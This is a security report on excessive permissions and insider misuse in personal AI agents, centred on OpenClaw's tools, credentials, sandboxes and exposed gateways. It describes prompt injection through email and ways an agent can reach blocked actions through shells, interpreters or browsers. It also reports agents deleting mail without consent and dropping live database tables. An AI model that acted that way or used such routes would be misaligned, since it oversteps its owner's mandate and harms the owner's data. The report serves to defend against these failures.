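# Insider misuse and excessive permissions in personal AI agents

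## What a personal AI agent is and where its powers come from

A personal AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks for a person by using tools on that person's devices and accounts. Besides answering in text like a chatbot, it can send an email, move a file or run a command, because its owner has linked it to a mailbox, a disk, a browser or a messaging app. Much of the harm an agent can do requires no break-in. Someone with legitimate access can do harm through it, deliberately or carelessly, which is called *insider misuse*. An agent may also have *excessive permissions*, meaning powers its tasks don't require, and the model can then do damage with them through an ordinary mistake.

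OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It runs on its owner's computer or a rented server, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, and uses a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek for reasoning. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by May 2026. OpenClaw is a convenient example because its developers document its permissions in detail.

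Tencent and Z.ai have announced services built on OpenClaw, and a smaller rival, NanoClaw, runs its agents inside containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex serve programmers, but they also combine a model, tools, and access to the user's files and accounts. Turning one into a personal agent takes little work. In *Wrangling my email with Claude Code*, the developer jlongster wanted the program to read Gmail, and one option was to write it a document explaining how to reach the mailbox and where to find the credentials.

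### From a chat message to a changed mailbox

Suppose an owner who has connected OpenClaw to Gmail types "tidy my inbox" into Telegram. The message goes to the Gateway, a single long-running process that holds all of the agent's messaging connections. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains that, by default, the Gateway accepts control connections only from programs on the same machine. Chat messages come from outside, so a separate setting determines whose messages the agent will act on. The *operator* is the person who controls such settings, usually the owner. A *permitted user* is anyone the settings allow to instruct the agent, including the operator.

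Next the software builds the text that the model will read. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists its parts as standing instructions, background files, any *skills* the operator has installed (written guides to particular jobs), and the conversation itself. The model also receives a list of *tools*, which are single operations the agent can call, such as reading a file, controlling a browser, sending a message or running a command. According to OpenClaw's *Overview*, the operator's policy removes disallowed tools from this list before the model runs.

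The model cannot access the mailbox itself. It produces a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, and software on the owner's machine carries out the call. For Gmail, the call is often a command that starts gog, a program for working with Google services through typed commands. The agent's access to Gmail comes from the tool that runs commands, the gog program, and the credential that gog uses. The gog skill is a set of instructions and grants no access. Qualcomm's *How to connect Gmail to OpenClaw* (2026), a beginner's tutorial, loosely describes the skill as what connects the agent to a Google account.

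That credential is an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The owner signed in to Google once and agreed to a list of permissions called *scopes*, and gog stored the resulting token on the computer. The program and token together form a *connector*, which links the agent to an outside service using credentials the user has granted. When a command arrives, Google's servers check the token and its scopes, but they cannot check who wrote the chat message or what that person meant.

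Gmail marks inbox messages with a label, and archiving a message removes that label. Google's server makes the change, gog returns the result, and the software adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then calls another tool or writes its reply. By default, this loop can run for up to 48 hours per attempt.

Those three words set the *mandate*: what the user has authorized the agent to do in this task. Reading and archiving surely fall inside it. Moving old newsletters to the trash may, depending on the owner, and writing to the owner's contacts does not. The agent's *effective authority* is everything it can in fact do once its tools, settings, credentials and surroundings are combined, and it is usually much larger. The quick start in OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), gog's project page, connects Gmail, Calendar and Drive together. With the default scopes, whose reach Google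 documents for developers, an agent that can also run commands ends up with these powers:

| Power | Where it comes from | Does tidying an inbox need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages, change labels, move mail to the trash | `gmail.modify` | Yes |
| Write and send email | `gmail.modify` | No |
| Create filters and change mail settings | `gmail.settings.basic` | Only if the owner wants new rules |
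| Read and change calendars and Drive files | Calendar and Drive scopes | No |
| Run other commands on the computer | The command tool | No, beyond starting gog |

The default set includes a third Gmail scope, which controls who can manage the mailbox. It works only for administrators of Google's business accounts, so a private owner cannot use it. Everything else in the table that the work does not need is an *excessive permission*.

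Some of this excess is hard to remove. The project page recommends two narrower Gmail grants, one for sending only and one for reading and sending, but neither can archive a message. Among gog's standard options, archiving requires the `gmail.modify` scope, which also allows sending. Google's developer reference, *Method*, also lists a `gmail.modify.restricted` scope for changing labels, but gog does not request it by default. gog accepts a switch that blocks sending for a single command, but here the model writes the command and so controls the switch. For a firmer limit, an operator can use a version of gog with the restriction built in.

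### Outsiders, insiders and surplus power

An agent like this can come to harm its owner by three routes, and each calls for a different defense.

One route starts with an outsider who breaks in or plants instructions where the agent will read them. Security researchers call planting instructions *prompt injection*. In the indirect form that Wang and colleagues describe, an attacker hides commands in a webpage, document, email or tool output, and the model treats them as part of its task. The attack can work because the owner's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model does not reliably distinguish between them. An inbox is a convenient target because anyone who knows the address can send text to it.

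A permitted user can also misuse the agent. For example, an owner might let a colleague ask a shared agent about meeting times, and the colleague might instead ask for the owner's letters from HR. That request breaks no technical rule. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. The developers describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Their description is informative because they handle the project's security reports, but they give no count to support it, and "someone" includes strangers let in by a loose setting as well as invited users.

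The remaining route needs no ill will. A model that takes "tidy" to include unsubscribing, answering and deleting will do all of these if its tools and credentials allow it. An action that the agent is technically able to take but that lies outside its mandate is *overreach*. In 2026, for example, an OpenClaw agent deleted mail that its owner had not agreed to delete.

This report covers both misuse by permitted users and permissions that an agent doesn't need. Outsiders still matter, because those extra permissions determine how much an attacker can gain. If an agent can only read and label mail, a planted instruction can make it misfile messages. If it can also send mail, the instruction can make it send the owner's correspondence to the attacker.

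### Principles from older systems

Engineers faced the problem of excessive permissions long before language models, on computers that many people shared. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the rule that a program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists *least privilege* among eight design principles that security engineers still teach. Under this rule, an agent that only summarizes mail would have only Google's read-only Gmail scope. In practice, an operator can't grant less than the smallest bundle of permissions on offer, as the case of `gmail.modify` shows.

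Another of the eight principles is *fail-safe defaults*, which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, rather than allow access unless a rule forbids it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An administrator who forgets to grant a permission soon hears about it because something stops working, but one who forgets to forbid something may never find out. For example, if an operator installs an add-on with ten new tools, a list of allowed tools keeps all ten off until the operator adds them, while a list of forbidden tools leaves all ten available from the first day.

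OpenClaw's defaults follow the principle only in part. The Gateway accepts only local connections, but commands on the host computer run without an approval prompt unless the operator changes the setting. OpenClaw defends this as an intentional choice for an agent with one trusted operator.

Least privilege concerns how much power a program has. A different weakness appears when a program uses legitimate power on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory.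 The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. A personal agent is in much the same position. When a member of a group chat asks for a document, the agent fetches it with the owner's credentials, and the storage service records the request as the owner's. Hardy proposed the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use, so that a person who names a file must also hand over the right to write to it. Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone granted the license.

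The closest thing to a standard account of these problems for language models comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets damaging actions follow from a model's unexpected or manipulated output, whatever caused the model to go wrong. The entry names three root causes:

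- *Excessive functionality*: the tool offers operations that the work does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents and picks an extension that can also change and delete them.
- *Excessive permissions*: the credential opens more than the work needs. An extension that only reads from a database logs in with an account that can also alter and delete records.
- *Excessive autonomy*: the agent takes high-impact actions with no independent check. An extension deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

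OWASP (2026) drew on research into thousands of real incidents for the next edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine attributes the rise to practitioners' views, so the rise is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, links the greater prominence of excessive agency to models that now carry out multi-step tasks instead of only generating text.

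Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy each have their own remedy. In an example from OWASP's 2025 entry, an assistant summarizes its owner's incoming email through an extension that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP lists three fixes, which are an extension that can only read mail, a login with a read-only scope, and a rule that the owner must press "send" on every draft. For the agent that tidies an inbox, a read-only login would prevent archiving, and gog's default grant includes sending, so the owner has to limit what the tool can do or approve what it sends.

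## How separate permissions combine into unintended powers

Operators usually read an agent's settings as a list, such as file writing off, email on and browser off. Even if every setting is accurate, the list can understate what the agent can do, because the agent can often get the same result with another tool. For example, blocking the file tool doesn't stop the agent from deleting a document with a shell command or a plugin.

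*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) defines effective authority much as the previous section did. Under this definition, it is broader than any single permission in an account system but narrower than the full set of the tools' advertised actions, because it excludes actions that are reliably blocked.

### One path needs every check, one action needs only one path

Call a *path* any way in which the agent can bring about an action: a particular tool, working in a particular place, with a particular credential. An action succeeds along a path only if it passes three checks:

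- The tool policy must let the model call the tool.
- The sandbox must let the call reach its target. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, whatever the model decides. Without one, this check stops nothing.
- The credential must carry the right to act, as a Gmail token does when its scopes cover sending. For a file on the owner's disk, the rights of the computer account that runs the agent take the credential's place.

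Let T, S and C stand for the actions that the tool policy, the sandbox and the credential allow along one path. The agent can do only what all three allow, which is the intersection T ∩ S ∩ C. Its effective authority E is the union of these intersections over all paths:

E = (T₁ ∩ S₁ ∩ C₁) ∪ (T₂ ∩ S₂ ∩ C₂) ∪ (T₃ ∩ S₃ ∩ C₃) ∪ …

An agent may have several paths to the same action. One refusal along a path blocks that path, but the agent can still perform the action if any other path is open. A line such as "file writing: denied" describes only one path, but it can easily be read to mean that the agent cannot write files at all.

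The formula covers single actions but not sequences, in which an agent can carry information from one tool to another. An agent that can read documents and send messages can disclose a document, although neither tool can do that alone. Security researchers have long drawn *attack graphs* to trace how separate conditions combine to cause harm, and Salomon and colleagues build on that work. They also concede that effective authority can be hard to enumerate, because an agent may discover new tools and credentials while it works, or call services that call other services. Any written list of paths is therefore best treated as a minimum.

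### A worked example

One sample policy in OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* allows `read`, `exec` (which runs shell commands) and the related `process` tool, but denies the browser and the file-changing tools `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`. Suppose an owner adopts this policy for an agent that should answer questions about a folder of household papers without changing them. The agent runs directly on the owner's computer, with no sandbox. Later, the owner attaches a mail connector and adds its sending tool to the allowed list.

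| Action | With the shell | After removing the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Read the papers | Yes, through `read` or the shell | Yes, through `read` |
| Write or delete files | Yes, through the shell | No |
| Upload a file to a website | Yes, through the shell | No |
| Email a file's contents to anyone | Yes, through `read` or the shell, then the connector | Yes, through `read`, then the connector |

OpenClaw's sample policy denies file writing, but the agent can still write files through shell commands. OpenClaw attaches a warning to the sample that these commands can write wherever the computer's file system allows. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that the tool policy filters tools by name and does not inspect what a command does once `exec` runs it.

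A mail connector can give an agent more power than its owner intended. The connector lets the agent send email, so if the agent also has a tool that reads files, it can email out any file it can read.

If the owner then removes the shell by denying `exec` and `process`, the agent can no longer write files, because the policy had already closed the other ways to do so. It can no longer upload either. It can still email the papers, since that never depended on the shell. To prevent this, the owner has to remove the sending tool, connect the mailbox with a credential that cannot send, or narrow what `read` can open. OpenClaw has an optional setting that confines the file tools to the agent's workspace folder. This would protect the owner's other documents, but not the papers if they are in that folder.

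The owner could instead keep the shell and run it in a sandbox with read-only access to the workspace. This blocks writes from the shell at the second check without changing the tool policy. Its effectiveness depends on what else the operator lets into the sandbox. OpenClaw can mount extra folders there, and the agent can write to them unless the operator marks them read-only. Mounting the control socket of Docker, the software that runs the sandbox, effectively gives the agent control of the whole host computer. A separate feature called *elevated mode* runs shell commands outside the sandbox for senders on an approved list.

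A sandbox enforces only the limits that someone chose. Zed, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, gives the example of an agent that asks for write access to the home folder. That folder contains `.ssh`, where many computers keep the keys that control remote logins. If the user grants the request, the agent can also write to `.ssh`, and Zed's sandbox will not stop it from adding a malicious key there.

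### Tools that reach further than their settings suggest

A common compromise is to keep the shell but allow only named programs. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an entry on its allowlist matches the program's location and, by default, ignores the arguments. For `wc`, which counts words, this hardly matters. For an interpreter such as `python3`, the arguments can contain an entire program, so a single entry permits whatever Python can do on that computer, including writing files and opening network connections.

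An older edition of OpenClaw's *Security* lists seven interpreters that need this caution, including Python, Node and Ruby. It recommends a setting called `strictInlineEval`, which requires a review or explicit approval when the code is part of the command itself. An agent that can also write files may be able to avoid this check by saving the same code as a script and running that, which is another case of two modest permissions combining into a large one.

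Programs that people don't usually think of as interpreters can have the same problem. OpenClaw lets a short list of "safe" text filters run without an allowlist entry, but it never accepts `awk`, `sed` or `jq` on that list. `jq` is popular for extracting values from structured data, but it can also load code from files and read environment data, where programs often keep secrets. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary utilities on a proprietary coding assistant's command allowlist could run arbitrary commands, even though its developers had excluded the commands they considered dangerous. Operators who choose programs for an allowlist because they sound harmless will probably make the same mistake.

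#### Credentials and browsers

OAuth scopes widen what the third check allows, as `gmail.modify` did when it gave the inbox agent the right to send mail. A connector can hide this extra permission by offering the model only a tool for reading mail. The agent can't send mail as long as that tool is its only way to use the token. But because only the tool imposes this limit, an agent that also has a shell on the same computer may be able to start the program that holds the token and give it a different command.

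A review of agent security research (Dehghantanha, 2026, *SoK*) lists over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through cloud services and other programming interfaces, and movement into further systems as one of the effects. The review classifies attacks but does not count them, so it supports the mechanism without showing how often it occurs.

Credentials can also spread between agents. Some owners run several agents on one Gateway, such as a powerful one for themselves and a restricted one for the family. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, each agent can have its own login profiles, but OpenClaw merges the shared profiles into every agent's set as a fallback. No setting prevents this, so an operator who wants only one agent to use a key should keep it out of the shared profiles.

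A browser gives an agent more authority than most connectors do, because it has no scopes. A website recognizes a logged-in browser by its session and lets it do whatever the user could do there by hand. If the agent uses a profile in which the owner is logged in to a mailbox, a shop and a bank, it can act in all three accounts. If an owner connects Gmail with a read-only token but also lets the agent use a browser logged in to Gmail, the agent can still send email by clicking the send button.

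OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends giving the agent a dedicated browser profile, with sync and password managers turned off where possible. It warns that attaching the agent to an existing Chrome session is no safer, since the agent can then act as the owner wherever that profile has access. OpenClaw's Chrome extension can limit the agent to seeing only the tabs that the user has put in a particular group. For new connections to a personal browser, however, the extension's recommended option is access to all tabs except incognito windows and Chrome's internal pages.

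#### Plugins and misleading labels

Plugins, which are add-ons whose code often includes new tools, avoid the tool policy in a different way. The policy can stop the model from calling those tools, but the plugin's code runs inside the Gateway's process, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells operators to treat it as trusted code. A weather plugin therefore runs with the Gateway's access even if the model never calls its tools. Even installing or updating a plugin executes code, and OpenClaw has no built-in way to block dangerous code at that stage, although operators can add their own check.

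Skills need similar care because OpenClaw can load a changed skill file on the agent's next turn. Anyone who can write to the skills folder, possibly including an agent with a file-writing tool, can therefore change the guidance the agent reads.

A tool's name or description may also understate what it does. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Security* notes that the `message` tool can, by default, send to other conversations and through other chat services. Its name suggests only a way to answer the person who is writing. An operator can confine the tool to the current conversation, but OpenClaw adds that this restriction does not replace limits on files, the shell or the sandbox. The tools for listing and reading sessions are similarly broad. Unless the operator changes the default, an agent that has them and runs outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every agent on the same Gateway,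 including conversations with other people.

Misleading labels matter more when software uses them to decide which tool calls need approval. Docker's agent software sorts tool calls into safe, destructive and unknown, and it treats tools annotated as read-only as safe. In its "balanced" mode, safe calls run without a prompt. A tool that changes data but is annotated as read-only would therefore run without a prompt, unless the operator had written a rule against it.

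#### Sub-agents

An agent can hand part of a job to a *sub-agent*, a separate run of the model with its own conversation. In OpenClaw, sub-agents can start further sub-agents to a depth of five by default, with up to five active at once under each session. A sub-agent starts with its parent's tool rules, or with another agent's if the parent delegates to that agent. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, OpenClaw then removes a fixed list of tools, even if the configuration allows them. The list includes `message`, the scheduler and the tool that reads the Gateway's configuration.

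This removal does limit sub-agents, but it too works by tool name. A sub-agent whose parent has the shell normally keeps the shell, so even without `message` it may be able to send email through a command-line mail program. Sub-agents also inherit the parent's sandbox setting by default. An operator can require a sandbox for a delegated job, and the job then fails if none is available.

Other products pass more permissions to sub-agents. Anthropic warns developers that when a parent agent runs in the mode that skips permission checks, all of its sub-agents do too, and that nobody can change this for a single sub-agent. A developer who enables that mode for the main agent therefore also enables it for sub-agents that may have different instructions and behave less cautiously.

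### When rules override one another

Each of the three checks can be set at several levels: the whole installation, an agent, a session, or a tool. In OpenClaw, the strictest setting takes precedence for some controls but not others, although operators often assume it always does.

| Control in OpenClaw | How the levels combine | Can a narrower level loosen a broader one? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of allowed and denied tools | Each level filters what the earlier ones left | No |
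| Tool profile (a ready-made base list) | The agent's profile replaces the global one | Yes |
| Sandbox mode | The agent's setting replaces the global one | Yes |
| Session permission mode | The session's mode replaces the configured rules for shell commands | Yes, but not the tool lists or the sandbox |
| Command setting for a single message | It applies on top of an explicit session mode | No |

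OpenClaw passes its tool lists through eight filters in sequence, and a later filter cannot restore a tool that an earlier one denied. However, the filtering starts from a profile, and an agent's own profile replaces the global one. If an operator sets the global profile to "minimal" but one agent has the profile "coding", that agent gets the coding tools. An operator who reads only the global settings would wrongly think the installation is locked down. OpenClaw's automatic audit checks for this combination. A firm prohibition is safer in the global deny list, because no agent's profile can override it.

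OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four modes for a session, from `read-only` to `full`. An approvals file on the host computer can set a minimum level of checking for shell commands, and most modes apply it. Explicitly choosing `full` overrides the file and turns off command approvals for that session, so only someone with administrator rights can choose it. If nobody has chosen a mode, the session follows the configured rules. If there are no such rules and no sandbox, it defaults to full access.

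The `read-only` mode handles the problem from the worked example well. It removes OpenClaw's file-changing tools and denies shell commands together, so the operator does not have to remember that shell commands can also change files. But some sessions run on another company's agent software, such as Codex, which can keep its own tools under its own permission controls.

Settings for a single tool can give a false impression of safety, as the file-tool denials did. By default, OpenClaw lets `apply_patch` edit files only inside the workspace, even when the rules for shell commands allow everything. An operator who tests this limit with `apply_patch` will find that it works, but a shell command can still write outside the workspace.

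Permission rules also differ between products, so someone used to one agent can misjudge what another will do. Docker's software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and uses the session's safety mode only when no rule matches, so an allow rule suppresses the prompt even in the strictest mode. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the permission mode determines whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. A mode with more prompts gives the user more chances to refuse, but doesn't change what an approved command can reach.

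### Six recurring patterns and the limits of updates

Salomon and colleagues, who work for Bluebear Security, a company that sells security technology for coding agents, propose a way to record such combinations as vulnerabilities. They start with a case reconstructed from one team's settings and logs. Three developers had turned off command approvals for their coding agents because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials that gave access to their employer's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems.

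The tables were temporary, and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost any data. But no control distinguished temporary tables from critical ones before the command ran. The missing approvals and the credentials together created this exposure, and the same agents could have caused a different kind of damage on a different task.

The paper calls such an exposure an *agentic posture vulnerability*. To qualify, the combination must persist beyond a single event, apply to work that people routinely give the agent, and put a serious effect within reach. That effect must also exceed the mandate, lack a check that it needs, or leave too little evidence for anyone to govern it. The authors combined their field observations with two existing guides, OWASP's entry on excessive agency and a draft set of controls called Agent Baseline, and arrived at six patterns. They wrote about coding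 agents, but personal agents offer close parallels:

- *Unsafe agency configuration*: the agent has too much autonomy for the systems it can reach. A personal agent that runs shell commands without prompts on its owner's main computer can fit this pattern.
- *Unreviewed installed capability*: plugins, skills or other extensions add authority that nobody approved.
- *Over-broad connector authority*: a connector offers writing, administrative or bulk operations that the task does not need, as when a mail summarizer can also send.
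- *Unmediated credential access*: the agent can read or reuse credentials that are broader or last longer than the task requires. A mailbox token within reach of the shell is an example.
- *Unobserved execution reach*: the agent can act through computers or services that do not record enough to show who did what.
- *Collapsed environment boundaries*: routine work can reach sensitive systems without any deliberate step. For a private owner, this might be a browser profile that is also logged in to the bank.

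The patterns overlap, and the authors do not present the list as complete. Their evidence is one anonymized case whose records they cannot release, so it cannot show how common any pattern is. The list is more useful for deciding where to look than for measuring risk.

Their argument about software updates is stronger, because it follows from how the exposures arise. An update repairs a product that doesn't behave as its makers intended. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026) records such a defect in OpenClaw under its identifier in CVE, a public catalog of product vulnerabilities. Some of the "safe" text filters could read files they weren't supposed to access, because OpenClaw checked a command before the shell expanded it into its final form. OpenClaw now makes the shell treat the command's arguments as literal text.

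In the worked example, by contrast, the shell, the file reader and the mail connector all behave as documented, so there is no defect for a developer to fix. OpenClaw closes reports about several such arrangements without action, including the default that lets one agent read another's sessions. The remedy has to change what the agent can reach or add a check before the agent reaches it. For the developers in the case above, the paper proposes read-only access to live databases by default, with temporary extra rights on request and a separate authorization before any command that alters a table's structure. An alert for only the command that deleted the tables would have missed other forms of the same problem. The paper therefore counts a fix as complete only after someone has tested every affected setup and confirmed that the agent can no longer cause the effect unchecked.

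Updates sometimes narrow an agent's authority, when developers change a default or remove an operation from a tool. OpenClaw's `gateway` tool could once change a short list of low-risk settings, but in the current version it can't write to the configuration at all. Agents now request lasting changes through a separate tool, `openclaw`. If the session has full access, even if only by default, OpenClaw applies the changes it permits without asking anyone.

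## How configuration mistakes let strangers reach an agent

An agent's *trust boundary* encloses the people and programs that its owner trusts equally with the agent's powers. For most personal agents, that is only the owner. Several ordinary settings can let outsiders instruct the agent or read its data. Owners often choose these settings for harmless reasons, such as using the agent from a phone. What an intruder can do next depends on the agent's effective authority.

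### Remote access

OpenClaw's Gateway listens on network port 18789, which also serves the Control UI, a web page for chatting with the agent and managing it. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that the `gateway.bind` setting determines where the Gateway accepts connections. Setting it to `loopback` admits only programs on the same machine, while `lan` opens the port on every network interface. A home router usually still blocks strangers, but on a rented server with a public address, anyone on the internet can try to connect unless a firewall stops them.

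Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, found in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that rented servers were the most common setting for exposed agents. Their owners wanted access from anywhere, and `lan` was the easiest option in the setup menu. In early 2026, choosing `lan` led to an error in the Control UI, because browsers could not prove a device's identity over an unencrypted connection. The error message included the name of a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that removed this check. For owners who turned it on, only a password or token protected the agent, and OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

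Some owners copied the same settings from a guide. A quick start from E2B, a hosting platform, uses `lan`, turns off the device checks, and, if the user does not supply a token, falls back to `my-gateway-token`, which anyone who has read the guide knows.

OpenClaw has since made these mistakes harder to make. Browsers now pair with a device key even over an unencrypted connection, and the setting that disabled device checks no longer has any effect. The Gateway will not start with a blank token or a published example token. A strong token still matters, because a program that presents it through the Gateway's web interface gets full operator rights, which the operator cannot narrow.

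A firewall can also fail to protect a Gateway that runs in a Docker container. Docker can *publish* the container's port, which makes it reachable through the host computer. Docker passes this traffic through its own forwarding rules, so the port may stay open even after the owner blocks it with ordinary firewall rules. The owner has to put the block in a separate set of rules that Docker checks first.

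#### Proxies that make strangers look local

Other owners left the Gateway on `loopback` and put a *reverse proxy* in front of it, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same machine. The proxy opens its own connection to the Gateway, so a stranger's request arrives from the local address 127.0.0.1. Early versions of the Gateway trusted these requests because they appeared to be local.

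*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that the Gateway had authentication disabled by default until late January 2026. According to the project's own security guide from 13 January, however, the setup wizard already generated a token. If an owner skipped the wizard or removed the token, any local connection could change the agent's configuration without one. When the Gateway was behind a proxy, strangers' connections also counted as local.

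When token or password protection is on, OpenClaw now rejects requests that come through a proxy on the same machine unless the operator has listed that proxy as trusted. If the proxy is trusted, OpenClaw takes the caller's address from a header that the proxy sends. The proxy must overwrite any value the caller put in that header, because a false address can survive if the proxy only adds to it.

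Owners can get remote access without either risk. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* suggests leaving the Gateway on `loopback` and connecting through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link to the server, or through Tailscale, which builds a private network between a person's devices.

### Whether the default caused the exposure

Accounts from early 2026 conflict on whether OpenClaw's default settings or its users' changes exposed it to the internet. Techzine, citing the security company SecurityScorecard, reported that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported that it accepts only local connections by default.

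Conflicting accounts of OpenClaw's default network setting are each right about a different type of installation. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checked the code of version 2026.2.6-3. A regular installation listened only locally by default and would not start on a wider setting without a token or password. The Docker configuration used the wider `lan` setting. In OpenClaw's documentation from late 2026, regular installations still default to `loopback`, while a Gateway that detects a container and has no explicit setting listens on all interfaces.

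A container normally has its own private network, so `loopback` inside it admits only programs in the same container, and the owner's browser could not connect from the host. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* gives this as the reason the setup script uses `lan`. That setting exposes an agent to the internet only if someone also publishes the port or attaches the container to a network that outsiders can reach. On a rented server, publishing the port can be enough.

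A regular installation of these versions therefore became exposed only after someone changed the setting or added a proxy or other public route. For container installations, the default setting contributed to the exposure. None of the internet-wide counts separates the two types of installation, so the share of exposure due to each is unknown.

An exposed agent's protection also depended on its software version. Developers tightened the token check for wider network settings on 26 January, and the first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without authentication. These changes protected only people who updated. In SecurityScorecard's February scan, 78% of the exposed instances still had one of the project's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot.

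### How many agents were exposed

Scanners used "exposed" for three conditions. An agent was *reachable* if its control page could be opened from the internet, *unauthenticated* if it accepted connections without a token or password, and *exploitable* if it ran a version with a known flaw. The large counts of exposed agents measured how many were reachable.

SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed OpenClaw instances in the first 24 hours of scanning, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact figure. SecurityScorecard's count soon passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives the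 latest dated count, from a search of Censys's data at the end of March.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Instances | How they were found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Title of the control page |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 in total | Daily scans of port 18789 |
| Infosecurity Magazine, citing SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 at 28,663 addresses | Page icons, certificates and domain records |
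| CyberDesserts, citing SecurityScorecard | Later in February | 135,000 | Continuous scanning |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Censys search for the product on four ports |

Cruz counted every distinct instance seen over 13 days, including any that had already gone offline, while the March figure covers only instances that had answered a scan very recently. In January, Censys searched for page titles with the two earlier names, so it would have missed agents already showing the new name.

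CyberDesserts compares counts of 135,000 and 63,070 exposed instances and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% after the February warnings, but the two counts come from different companies. Censys's own figures rose almost threefold between January and March, although the search method changed. The evidence therefore doesn't establish when exposure peaked or whether it fell. Claw Times summarizes an interview in which a Cato Networks researcher checked Censys live and found almost half a million instances. CyberDesserts' figure of 63,070 is about an eighth of that, but it is the better guide because it comes with the exact query.

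Far fewer agents seem to have been open to anyone without a token, but the evidence is thin. Censys found that most of the 21,639 instances it counted still required one. According to HackingPassion, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found more than 1,800 control pages. Eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were somewhere in between. A University of Hong Kong alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, reports more than 900 unauthenticated instances. The last two sets of figures are secondhand and hard to reconcile.

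Estimates of exploitable agents vary too. SecurityScorecard's post puts the share of vulnerable deployments at 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine, citing the company, puts it at 63%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the computer. That is about 32% of the 40,214. Fixes already existed for the flaws that allowed this, so these agents were at risk mainly because their owners had not updated them.

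Attackers were also looking for such agents. Fogel and Cohen set up a *honeypot*, a decoy that imitated a Gateway, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers ignored the language model and sent commands directly to the Gateway. At the end of March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses scanning port 18789, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses that port too, so not all of the scans were aimed at OpenClaw.

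### Open chats and shared histories

An agent with no exposed port can still take instructions from strangers through its messaging accounts. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages:

- `pairing`, the default for most chat services, gives an unknown sender a code and ignores their messages until the owner approves it.
- `allowlist` blocks everyone whom the owner has not listed.
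- `open` accepts anyone, and takes effect only if the owner also adds an asterisk to the list of permitted senders.
- `disabled` ignores all direct messages.

An owner might choose `open` so that friends or customers don't have to wait for approval. Anyone who finds the account can then instruct the agent. Unless the owner has set a separate list for commands, the asterisk also lets everyone on that chat service use the agent's typed control commands, which is easy to miss.

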